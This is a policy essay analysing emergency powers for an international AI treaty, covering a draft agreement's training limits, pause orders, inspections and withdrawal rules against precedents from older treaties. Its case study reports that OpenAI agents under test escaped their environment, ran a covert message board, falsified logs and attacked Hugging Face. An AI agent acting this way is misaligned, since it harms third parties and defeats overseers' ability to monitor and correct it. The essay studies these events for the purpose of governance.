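Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a fifteen-article draft agreement with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that argues superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cause human extinction. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist and describe their figures as best guesses.

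The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues relate these limits to Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Operations used in training | What the draft requires above this limit | Time for 16 H100 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² (ten billion trillion) | The state reports the run, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing | About a week |
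| 10²³ | A ban on further training of models that already existed when the agreement began | About ten weeks |
| 10²⁴ | A ban on all training | About two years |

On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 of these chips would reach the highest limit in about three hours. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took roughly three times as many operations as the draft would allow, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues set it this low because the same computing power can train stronger models as methods improve. The draft also restricts research into such methods. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s would have to move to a declared and monitored site within 120 days.

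An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and make all "proactive" decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would monitor chips and training. The Council would appoint the Director-General for four years and could recall them.

### Thirty days without a vote

If "inaction poses a security risk," Article III of the draft allows the Director-General to immediately change the limits on training, the size of cluster that requires monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

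This would be the fastest route to a binding duty examined so far, because it requires no session or vote and the new limit takes effect on the day it is made. WHO's Director-General can also act alone, but only to give advice, so governments would probably examine the AI Director-General's mandate much more closely before agreeing to it.

Putting the change into national law could still take time. The draft requires governments to pass laws penalising banned research, but it does not require a law that automatically applies a new training limit to companies. Monitoring at the data centres might partly make up for this. Inspectors may be on site, and the permitted methods include chips that the Council can switch off remotely if it cannot verify compliance. Switching them off would presumably count as a proactive decision, so the United States and China would have to agree.

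It is unclear whether one Council member can cancel an emergency change before the thirty days end. Article III lets each member veto the Technical Body's decisions, with no exception for emergencies. The commentary says the body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". On this reading, an American or Chinese objection could end the change within hours.

The emergency clause, however, suggests that members cannot veto such changes immediately. It says the changes "remain in effect for thirty days" and mentions the members' veto only in connection with what happens afterwards. If a member could veto a change from the start, the thirty days would guarantee nothing. This reading better fits the purpose of an emergency power, but the general veto is written so broadly that a government could reasonably argue for using it at once. The dispute would also arise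 at the worst time, since the government most likely to object is the one whose companies had to stop training.

After thirty days, the change continues only if both governments agree, so either can end it by doing nothing. Article XIV lets the Technical Body make ordinary technical changes, subject to a veto, which suggests that those changes stand unless someone objects. An urgent limit could therefore expire because a government did not respond, even though the same limit would have remained if made through the ordinary procedure. A careful Director-General would start both procedures on the same day. The draft also does not settle whether the Director-General could renew an expired change by reissuing it.

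### Raising a limit in an emergency

The clause covers "changes" to the limits, so on its wording the Director-General could raise them as well as lower them. The condition about inaction makes raising them harder to justify but does not rule it out. Suppose criminals were using a stolen model to attack hospitals, and a company wanted to train a larger one to find and fix the weaknesses being exploited. The Director-General could then argue that keeping the limit was itself a security risk.

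Scher and colleagues do not seem to have intended this. Their commentary on Article XIV says the agreement resists short-term pressure to relax its limits because relaxing them requires consensus in the Council. But if the emergency clause can be used to relax limits as well as tighten them, one official can relax them for a month.

A temporary increase is also much harder to undo than a temporary cut. Developers can resume training when a cut expires, having lost at most thirty days, but any model they train during an increase still exists after it expires. At the rate given above, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 250 times the banned number of operations in thirty days. There is little need for temporary increases, because Article IV already lets the Technical Body authorise exceptions above the ban for safety evaluations, medical technology and other uses the Director-General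 considers safe, subject to the Council's veto.

### The pause order

Article IV gives the Technical Body a separate power to order a pause in training if its monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause can cover one training run or a whole class of runs, and lasts, with no fixed end date, until the Technical Body considers it safe to continue.

Scher and colleagues do not explain why a pause can last indefinitely when an emergency change to the limits cannot. One likely reason is that a pause is based on evidence about a particular system, which would not become safer just because thirty days had passed. An automatic end would also reward a developer for waiting instead of fixing the problem. Training at this scale already needs permission, so pausing one run is more like suspending a licence than making a new rule for everyone.

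This reasoning is much weaker when a pause covers a whole class of training runs. The Technical Body could pause all training that uses a certain method or exceeds a certain size, which would have much the same effect as lowering the limit but would avoid the thirty-day restriction. The draft sets no deadline for reviewing the pause and gives the developer no right of appeal.

The main check is again each Council member's veto, which seems to apply to pause orders too. The veto favours the countries with the largest developers. The United States and China could each cancel a pause imposed on one of their own companies, while every other state would have to obey. The other Council member could not easily restore the pause, since a run needs its inspectors' approval only before it starts.

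The order also applies only to training. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested, so a power to pause training would not clearly have covered them. Article VII comes closer, because it requires operators to switch chips off when the Technical Body cannot rule out their use for prohibited activities. But an operator could show that it was running an old, permitted model, however much damage the model was doing. If the training limits had been in force for years, they might have prevented such a capable system from being built. They would not help much against the many powerful models that existed before the agreement began.

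### Inspections and the use of force

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but require faster access. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the draft's Council calling for an inspection, whereas the Convention allows up to 108 hours after the team arrives. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Council stops it, but an AI inspection would need consensus in the draft's Council, so the United States and China could each prevent an inspection of their own sites.

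If the institutions fail, Article XII of the draft allows member states to take "Protective Actions", including cyber operations and military strikes on AI hardware. These are meant to be a last resort, after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, but in an emergency a state can skip those steps and act on its own assessment of the evidence. It needs no prior decision by the Executive Council, which reviews the action afterwards, whereas two governments must agree before inspectors can enter a building.

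The legal basis is doubtful as well. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a case where "an armed attack occurs". Many states deny that it covers strikes against a danger that has not yet materialised. Members could agree not to retaliate against one another, but under Article 103 their agreement could not override the Charter's ban on the use of force, and it could not take away the rights of states outside it.

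### What still needs an amendment

Article XIV of the draft leaves technical definitions and methods to the Technical Body. Fundamental changes to the purposes of the articles or to how the agreement is governed require a formal amendment. Adding members with a veto to the Council would probably require an amendment, and a new power to order finished models to stop running might too.

Amendments under this draft would be unusually fast. The Executive Council sends the proposal to all parties with an explanation, and the amendment takes effect when the Council members reach consensus. The draft sets no minimum circulation period and requires no vote of the other parties and no ratification. In theory, two governments could rewrite the duties of more than a hundred others in a day. This would be lawful if those states had accepted the clause when they joined, but many would surely hesitate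 to do so.

The United States might have trouble with the clause too, despite its seat on the Council. The US court that ruled on methyl bromide in 2006 was uneasy with the idea that an international body could change a treaty without the Senate's approval. An amendment agreed by the President's representative and a Chinese official would raise the same concern in a much more sensitive field.

The draft contains no article on how it enters into force. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, it would become binding only once every negotiating state had consented. Scher and colleagues expect a real agreement to contain many more details. The entry-into-force rule matters a good deal for speed because the Director-General's emergency power cannot exist before the agreement does. They imagine that governments might first build trust in several stages, the second of which includes secure communication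 channels between senior American and Chinese officials. The incident channel announced in September 2026 sounds similar.

### A pause on the finding of safety institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty without a governing council of great powers. Government AI safety institutes, which already test models in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, would set a computing power threshold and examine models above it during development. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the member states "should ensure its development is paused".

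Under this proposal, technical experts would make the emergency decision, and no state would have an explicit veto. The treaty would set the duty in advance and the institutes' finding would trigger it, so governments would not need to convene. The proposal is a recommended outline and leaves many details open, including whether one institute's finding is enough, what happens when two institutes disagree, and who decides when the pause ends.

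Which institute examines which model could matter just as much. Scholefield and colleagues note that, for security reasons, an institute may be able to carry out the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country. The American and Chinese institutes would then each judge their own country's models and be expected to trust the other's results. A government that did not want a pause could pressure its own institute before any finding was published, which other states would find harder to notice than a veto.

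The proposal also leaves a gap in the standard of proof. It says the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But the duty to pause arises when the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on them. If they are unsure, the model fails the first standard without triggering the duty to pause, and that may be the usual case in an emergency. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing is still immature. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and a model that answers dangerous biology questions correctly may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

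They also review other proposals, whose suggested limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, although the proposals do not all attach the same restrictions to them. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review their limit, whereas Heim and Koessler think revisions may be needed every couple of months. A conference of governments could hardly negotiate that often, which is a good reason to let a technical body revise the figures.

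### Leaving during an emergency

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, focuses on how a limit should end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used in training, and that a few weaker AI powers have not joined. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and wider harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

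Finke does not provide for emergency orders, but his analysis of time limits applies to them. He warns that if developers expect a restriction to end, they can use the remaining time to prepare for a rapid restart. A company facing a thirty-day limit could likewise gather data and chips to use on day thirty-one, especially if it knew its government would refuse to extend the limit.

He would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could leave in time to compete with an outside country that had just started to build. Nearly three quarters of the 86 treaties in a study that Finke cites require longer notice. He would omit the clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

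A state could not use this clause to escape a thirty-day order. Even if it gave notice on the day of the order, it would remain bound for the whole thirty days, and for about three months more if the other members extended the order. Under Finke's rule, however, a government facing an open-ended pause could announce its withdrawal on the first day and let its company resume training four months later, even if the danger remained. It could cite the pause itself as the extraordinary event, and neither Finke's proposal nor the Scher draft names a body to decide whether that claim is justified.

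The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice and places much heavier burdens on a state that leaves. Before the year ends, the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Afterwards, other states may still take Protective Actions against it. These terms would prevent a quick return to training if the state complied, but a government determined to leave might well refuse to give up its chips. As Finke's example shows, a long notice period would also keep the members under the limit for a year while an outside country built the data centres to overtake them.

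Governments can also prepare a withdrawal long before they use it. North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT in 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. When it revived the notice in January 2003, it claimed that it had to wait only the one remaining day. Other governments disputed this, but the NPT has no rule on suspended notices. Neither AI proposal has one, so a state could give notice in a quiet period, suspend it just before it takes effect, and later claim the right to leave within a day of receiving an emergency order.

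## Which emergency powers an AI treaty would need

Several international bodies can create a legal duty within days, while others need more than a year even when their members agree. The times in this table are for a session that meets as soon as the rules allow and whose members vote for the measure.

| Procedure | Fastest time to a binding duty | What it can require | Who can block it | If there is no decision | What national law must add |
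|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council order | Same day | Sanctions, or a halt to a dangerous activity | Any permanent member, or any seven members | No duty arises, but nine members can send the matter to the General Assembly | Power to enforce the order against companies |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | About five days | Access to a named site | 31 of the 41 Council members | The inspection goes ahead | A right to enter private sites |
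| IAEA special inspection | Same day (16 days in 1993) | Access to undeclared nuclear sites | Half of the Board members voting | Only routine inspections continue | A right to enter private sites |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Just over six months | Lower limits on listed chemicals | More than a third of those voting, or half of either the developed or the developing countries voting | Existing limits continue | A statute that gives later adjustments effect |
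| Amendment to WHO's health regulations | 16 months | Reporting and health measures | Half of the members voting; any state can also exempt itself | Existing rules continue | Reporting duties and border powers |
| IMO tacit acceptance | 22 months | Technical rules for ships | More than a third of those voting; later, a third of the parties, or parties with half of the tonnage | Existing rules continue | Rules for ships and ports |
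| Emergency change in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Same day | Tighter limits on AI training | The United States or China | The change ends after thirty days | A law that applies new limits to companies |

In every case, the speed depends on consent that states gave when they joined the treaty. The quick procedures mostly concern one state or one site, while changing general rules takes longer. The Security Council is the main exception. In 2001, seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, it ordered every state to freeze terrorist funds.

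The procedures differ most in what happens after a deadlock. If the OPCW's Executive Council cannot agree, the inspection still goes ahead. In most other bodies, a deadlock leaves the existing rules in place, which favors any state that wanted no action. Some duties need no decision. For example, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing a possible health emergency, because it accepted that duty when it joined.

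### The attack of July 2026 under each procedure

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

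Suppose that an AI treaty body heard of the link on 20 July, met at once and agreed to act. If it had used the procedures of the existing regimes, its first binding duty would have begun on these dates:

| Procedure | First binding duty | Growth in AI task length since 20 July, if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council order, or emergency change in the Scher draft | 20 July 2026 | None |
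| Chemical weapons inspection | Access by 25 July 2026 | Hardly any |
| IAEA special inspection, at the pace of 1993 | 5 August 2026 | 1.1 times |
| New treaty, at the pace of 1986 | 21 January 2027 | 2.8 times |
| Montreal adjustment, in force on notice | Late January 2027 | 2.8 times |
| Montreal adjustment, with the usual six-month wait | Late July 2027 | 8 times |
| Amendment to the health regulations | 20 November 2027 | 16 times |
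| IMO tacit acceptance | 20 May 2028 | 45 times |

Even a same-day order would have come a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, too late to protect the company. OpenAI had already begun to stop the test runs on 19 July, after a security alert. An order could still have kept the models switched off and secured the evidence.

The agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed such access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. If the team had been required to report what it saw, a treaty body could have learned of the access about six weeks before the attack.

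Copying WHO's 24-hour rule would not have achieved this. That deadline starts when a government has assessed an event, and the people leading OpenAI's response in early July did not yet understand the importance of what their colleagues had seen. For AI, the deadline should probably start when anyone at the company sees an agent leave the environment it is supposed to stay in.

Governments would also have to agree on which incidents count. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that the United States and China could notify each other when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two countries to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack would count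 under Triolo's suggestion but probably not under Chan's.

### What the trend can and cannot show

The growth figures are based on a measure by METR, an American group that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that this length doubles roughly every four months. In May, the UK AI Security Institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires success four times out of five.

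The length doubles every four months, so after *t* months it has multiplied by 2 to the power of *t*/4. It multiplies by about 1.2 during a thirty-day delay, by 8 during a twelve-month delay and by 16 during a sixteen-month delay.

These results depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026 put it at 89 days since 2024, but at about seven months since 2019. Over twelve months, the faster rate gives about 17-fold growth and the slower one about 3-fold. METR also considers its current tasks too short to measure anything above 16 hours reliably, and the best systems had reached that length by spring 2026.

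Task length does not measure danger, so a system that can work on its own for eight times as long, mostly on software, is not necessarily eight times as harmful. The trend also comes from a period with no international limits on training, and a treaty that worked would slow it. Still, the figures show that a thirty-day wait and a sixteen-month wait are different kinds of problem, whichever doubling time is right.

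### A temporary stop order on a named model

An AI treaty might need six powers, judging by the older treaties. The voting rules and time limits below are inferences from how those treaties have worked, and no government has proposed them.

The narrowest power is to order a halt to a named training run or to a particular use of a named model. The closest precedents are the Security Council's 2006 order that Iran suspend uranium enrichment and the pause order in the Scher draft. That pause covers only training, so it would not have applied to the July attack, when OpenAI was testing the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI reported that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, also reproduced an exploit and copied private test data into a public dataset. Both models were running with reduced safeguards, so an order could have banned running either one without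 its normal safeguards and left ordinary customers unaffected.

The head of the treaty's technical body should be able to give this order alone, because a vote takes time and the evidence is technical. The order would last thirty days. The governing council could cancel it early by a two-thirds vote or extend it by a simple majority, and the developer's home state would have no vote in either case. If the council deadlocked, the order would stay in force until the thirtieth day and then lapse. The official could issue a second order only on new evidence, which would settle a point the Scher draft leaves open.

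The United States and China would be reluctant to give up a veto over orders to their own companies. In November 2026 Donald Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Chemical Weapons Convention is one encouraging precedent, because the United States, Russia and China all joined it even though none of them can veto an inspection of its territory that another member requests. But no member has requested one, so nobody knows whether a great power would accept it.

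A delayed veto might be a workable compromise. The developer's home state could cancel an order only after seven days and only if it published its reasons. Outside experts would then have a week to examine the system before it could run again. This is much weaker than a thirty-day order but better than a veto that a government can use within the hour.

Governments need national law to impose the order on companies. In the methyl bromide case, an American court would not enforce a later decision by treaty parties that Congress had not made part of American law. Each member would therefore need a statute that names a regulator, requires it to pass on an order within a day and sets penalties. The statute should also let the company appeal quickly without suspending the order. Such a law may come late, as when Congress passed its main act on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, a year after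 the Convention entered into force. An AI treaty could avoid this gap by not counting a country's ratification until its national law exists.

Inspectors could verify a stop order fairly well at a known data centre. Scher and colleagues list methods including cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. These checks are better at detecting a large training run than at showing how someone is using a finished model. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with enough chips can run a copy. Nobody could verify an order to stop using that model everywhere, so the treaty body should not issue one. It could still order companies under its members' control to stop hosting the model.

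### Preserving evidence and admitting inspectors

OpenAI's agents had turned an internal service for software packages into a message board. On 5 July, after an outage, the company's security team opened an incident. The team later rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and nobody leading that work understood what the board was for. Some record must have survived, since OpenAI later dated the first message to 12 May, but this kind of repair can easily destroy evidence that investigators need.

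A duty to preserve evidence should therefore begin automatically when a company reports an incident, or when the technical body tells it that one has probably occurred. Because this would require no vote, a deadlock could not block it. The company would copy its logs and save the model before making repairs. The duty could end after ninety days unless an inspection was still open. The nearest precedent is the duty of WHO's members to keep sending information after they report an outbreak.

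The duty must also specify how to keep the evidence. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. Copies stored on a system the agents can reach are therefore of little use. The model itself needs protection from theft and further use. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it after the July attack. Those steps would satisfy a sensible preservation order, but deleting the model would not.

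OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, another American research group, to investigate how the models had behaved. They published their findings on 26 August, 37 days after the company made the link. This was a useful check, but OpenAI chose the reviewers and agreed the terms with them. A treaty could give inspectors access on terms the company does not control.

For inspections, the Convention's 12-hour rule is a better model than the Scher draft, which requires both the American and Chinese governments to approve. Any member could start an inspection by requesting one, and only three quarters of the council could stop it. The draft's 24-hour deadline for a state to open a site is worth keeping, as is its cap of twenty inspections a year in any one country, which would limit harassment. The draft also requires both the inspected state and the requesting state to approve the inspectors.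 That could become a second way to delay inspections unless the members agree on a list of names in advance, as the draft seems to intend.

During those 24 hours, the draft lets officials from other member states watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That may catch someone moving chips, but a company can delete a log or send it abroad electronically in seconds. The preservation duty must therefore bind the company before the inspectors arrive.

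The inspectors' mandate could end after thirty days unless a simple majority extends it. National law would have to give inspectors a right of entry, including a fast way to obtain a warrant where the constitution requires one, and protect any trade secrets they see. It should also protect employees who report violations. Scher and colleagues propose making non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against them and having members offer them asylum. The events of late May suggest that these protections are worth having, because a few employees may know about a problem long before the rest of the company.

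### Tightening a limit within preset bounds

The objection about consent is stronger against general limits than against an order to one company. A state that ratifies a limit on training might find, a year later, that other governments have halved it. Preset bounds would meet much of this objection. Suppose a treaty bans training above 10²⁴ operations and allows the limit to be lowered only as far as 10²³. A parliament that approves the treaty then knows the strictest limit it could face. The bounds would also reduce the constitutional problem that troubled the American court, because Congress could write the full range into a statute and let later decisions set a figure within it.

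Montreal Protocol adjustments are the best precedent for the voting rule. Under a similar rule, a decision would need the support of two thirds of the members voting, including a majority of the states with large data centres and a majority of the rest. The United States and China would have less power than under the Scher draft, which gives them a veto, but they would still have a good deal of influence among the states with large data centres.

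A six-month circulation period would be too long for an emergency, so the head of the technical body should be able to lower the limit immediately, as in the thirty-day clause of the Scher draft. But if the lower limit lapses whenever members fail to act, its opponents need only delay a decision, as 57 states did at the IMO in October 2025. If it stays in force until members cancel it, its supporters can keep it in place by delaying the decision to cancel.

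One solution is to require a vote by day 60. A vote against the lower limit would end it at once. If the members did not vote, the limit would continue for another 60 days and then end. Opponents would have to defeat the measure openly, and supporters would still need to win a vote within four months. By then, task length would have doubled on the trend used above. The official should have no power to raise the limit, because a model trained under a higher limit would still exist after that limit ended.

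The lower bound on the training limit should depend on what inspectors can check. The Scher draft lets anyone keep a cluster of up to sixteen H100 chips without monitoring. If the treaty body lowered the limit to 10²² operations, a developer could break it in a week on one of these unmonitored clusters.

Lowering the permitted cluster size at the same time would help only if inspectors could find the smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 of these chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A limit far below 10²³ might therefore restrain only developers willing to obey it.

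### Bringing a new technique under control

A limit on computing power may not cover a danger that comes from a new method. OpenAI believes that its agents' unauthorised communication resulted from training that let agents work together. A treaty body might want to suspend that kind of training in large runs until researchers understand the problem. OpenAI's explanation could be wrong, which is a reason to make the suspension temporary.

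Existing treaties handle new dangers in different ways. Under the Montreal Protocol, parties must amend the treaty to add a chemical, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban covered Novichoks before members listed them. An AI treaty could similarly ban training methods that create a serious risk of losing control, but companies and governments would disagree far more about which methods qualify than chemists do about which substances are toxic.

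Scher and colleagues propose a whitelist instead. Training runs above 10²² operations could use only methods that the technical body had approved. A new method would be illegal at that scale until the body approved it, so a deadlock would keep it banned. This is the safest default in an emergency, but it would also hold back harmless methods and give the body great influence over research. It also would not cover everything that happened in July, because the list applies to methods that change a model during training, and much of the agents' cooperation took place while OpenAI was testing them.

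Removing a method from the list affects every developer, so it should need more than one official's decision. After a written scientific assessment, two thirds of the members voting could suspend a method for six months. A permanent ban could follow through the slower procedure for annexes or through an amendment. A suspension with a fixed end would deal with such a danger better than the open-ended pause in the Scher draft.

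A ban on training methods is harder to verify than a limit on computing power, because power use does not reveal which method a developer is using. Inspectors would have to read the training code. The draft requires developers to show all of their code and the data before a large run, and companies would probably resist this more than any other form of inspection. Even so, a developer could use a banned method on a small undeclared cluster with little risk of discovery.

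National laws should restrict the use of a method in large runs but not its publication, because a ban on publishing research would raise serious free-speech questions in some countries. Scher and colleagues point to *United States v. The Progressive*, a 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether an American ban on publishing nuclear secrets was constitutional. A treaty that relied on such a ban being constitutional might fail in court during its first emergency.

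### Suspending a member's privileges

The precedents are Russia's suspension from the Human Rights Council, which took three days, and the suspension of Syria's voting rights in the OPCW, which took more than nine months. Both decisions needed two thirds of the votes cast.

An AI treaty could let members suspend a state's privileges by the same majority, with that state excluded from the vote. If the vote failed, the state would keep its privileges, which seems the right default for a penalty. The suspension should end when the technical body confirms that the state has complied, or after a year unless members renew it. Syria had to wait until July 2026 for a fresh decision, although its government had changed in December 2024.

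Losing its vote did not move the Assad government, so an AI treaty would need to be able to suspend privileges that a state would miss more, most obviously access to chips. The Scher draft presumes approval for AI chip sales between members and refusal for sales to everyone else. Members could treat a suspended state as an outsider if their export-control laws already allowed them to refuse a licence on that ground. This would hurt a country that imports all its chips, but it would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of them, or on China, which is developing its own supply.

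Such pressure can also drive a state out of the treaty. Russia announced that it was leaving the Human Rights Council on the day of its suspension, and North Korea gave notice under the NPT within weeks of the IAEA Board's demand for access. No treaty can physically keep a member in, but drafters can prevent a state from quickly escaping its obligations by withdrawing. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases a departing state from further performance "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so an AI treaty could keep any order issued before the withdrawal took effect in force until the order's own end date. It should also require a state that suspends its withdrawal notice to serve the full notice period again if it later decides to leave, which would rule out the argument North Korea made in 2003.

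The four months' notice of withdrawal that Finke suggests would be enough for thirty-day orders. Longer notice is easier to defend for duties that last for years, such as keeping large chip clusters under monitoring.

### Referral to the Security Council

The last resort is to refer the matter to the Security Council, as the IAEA Board did with North Korea in 1993. The Council took forty days to respond, with a resolution that contained no order. But unlike the treaty body, the Council could bind states outside the AI treaty.

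Referral creates no duties by itself, so it does not need a high voting threshold or an end date. If a state ignored a stop order for seven days, the head of the technical body could be required to send the evidence to the UN Security Council without a vote, so that a deadlocked governing council could not block the referral. States that already have laws for carrying out UN sanctions would need to check that these laws cover computing power and AI models as well as trade and bank accounts.

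The veto limits the value of a power to refer cases to the UN Security Council. Referral would be most useful against a developer that no permanent member wanted to defend, or when the great powers had already settled the matter among themselves. The treaty's own orders must therefore be able to take effect without the Council.

### What can wait for an amendment

A treaty change can wait for ratification if a temporary order can control the danger in the meantime. Members could vote to suspend a training method and use the time to negotiate a permanent ban. They should be able to renew a suspension only a limited number of times, or it could become an amendment that no parliament had approved. WHO's temporary recommendations already have a limit on renewals.

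Other important changes are rarely urgent, such as adding members to the governing council, giving the technical body new kinds of power, changing the withdrawal rules and permanently raising a training limit. A sixteen-month delay to any of these could be frustrating, but it would not let a dangerous system run. Any authority to use force should also wait for full ratification, because a mistaken use of force would do much more harm than a thirty-day stop.

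The bounds on emergency limits belong in this group too. Experts may decide after a few years that the floor of 10²³ operations is too high. But if the technical body could change the bounds as well as the limits, states would no longer know what they had accepted.

### Would an informal agreement be faster?

Some governments may prefer to rely on phone calls instead of a treaty, and the events of 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI stopped its test runs, isolated the research model and delayed other training without an international order. In September, the United States and China agreed to notify each other of serious incidents, and UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that they also planned to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

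Formal talks can be far slower. On 21 November 2026, a conference on conventional weapons agreed to spend two more years working towards a possible accord on autonomous weapons, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Seven countries had wanted to begin negotiating binding rules. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block such negotiations. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that it was the fourteenth year of talking.

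That record is a good argument against negotiating an AI treaty by consensus among all states, but a weaker one against emergency powers, which a treaty body would use only after the negotiations had ended. Informal arrangements also work best when the party that must act wants to. OpenAI acted quickly on 19 and 20 July, but it had let the problem continue for weeks before that. A promise to notify another government would not have helped during those weeks, because the American government had no report to pass on.

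Triolo similarly told VOA that, for the channel between Washington and Beijing, both governments would first need national systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notification. A treaty would need the same preparations. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can manage now. If he is right, the realistic first step is a working channel, and a binding stop order will have to come later.

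However, a small treaty need not take much longer than an informal deal. States can consent to be bound by signing, and the 1986 nuclear notification treaty needed the consent of only three states and a thirty-day wait to take effect. If the United States, China and one other country agreed on a duty to report incidents and preserve evidence, they could be bound by it a month later. Other states could join afterwards, and the members could add stronger powers once their national laws were ready.
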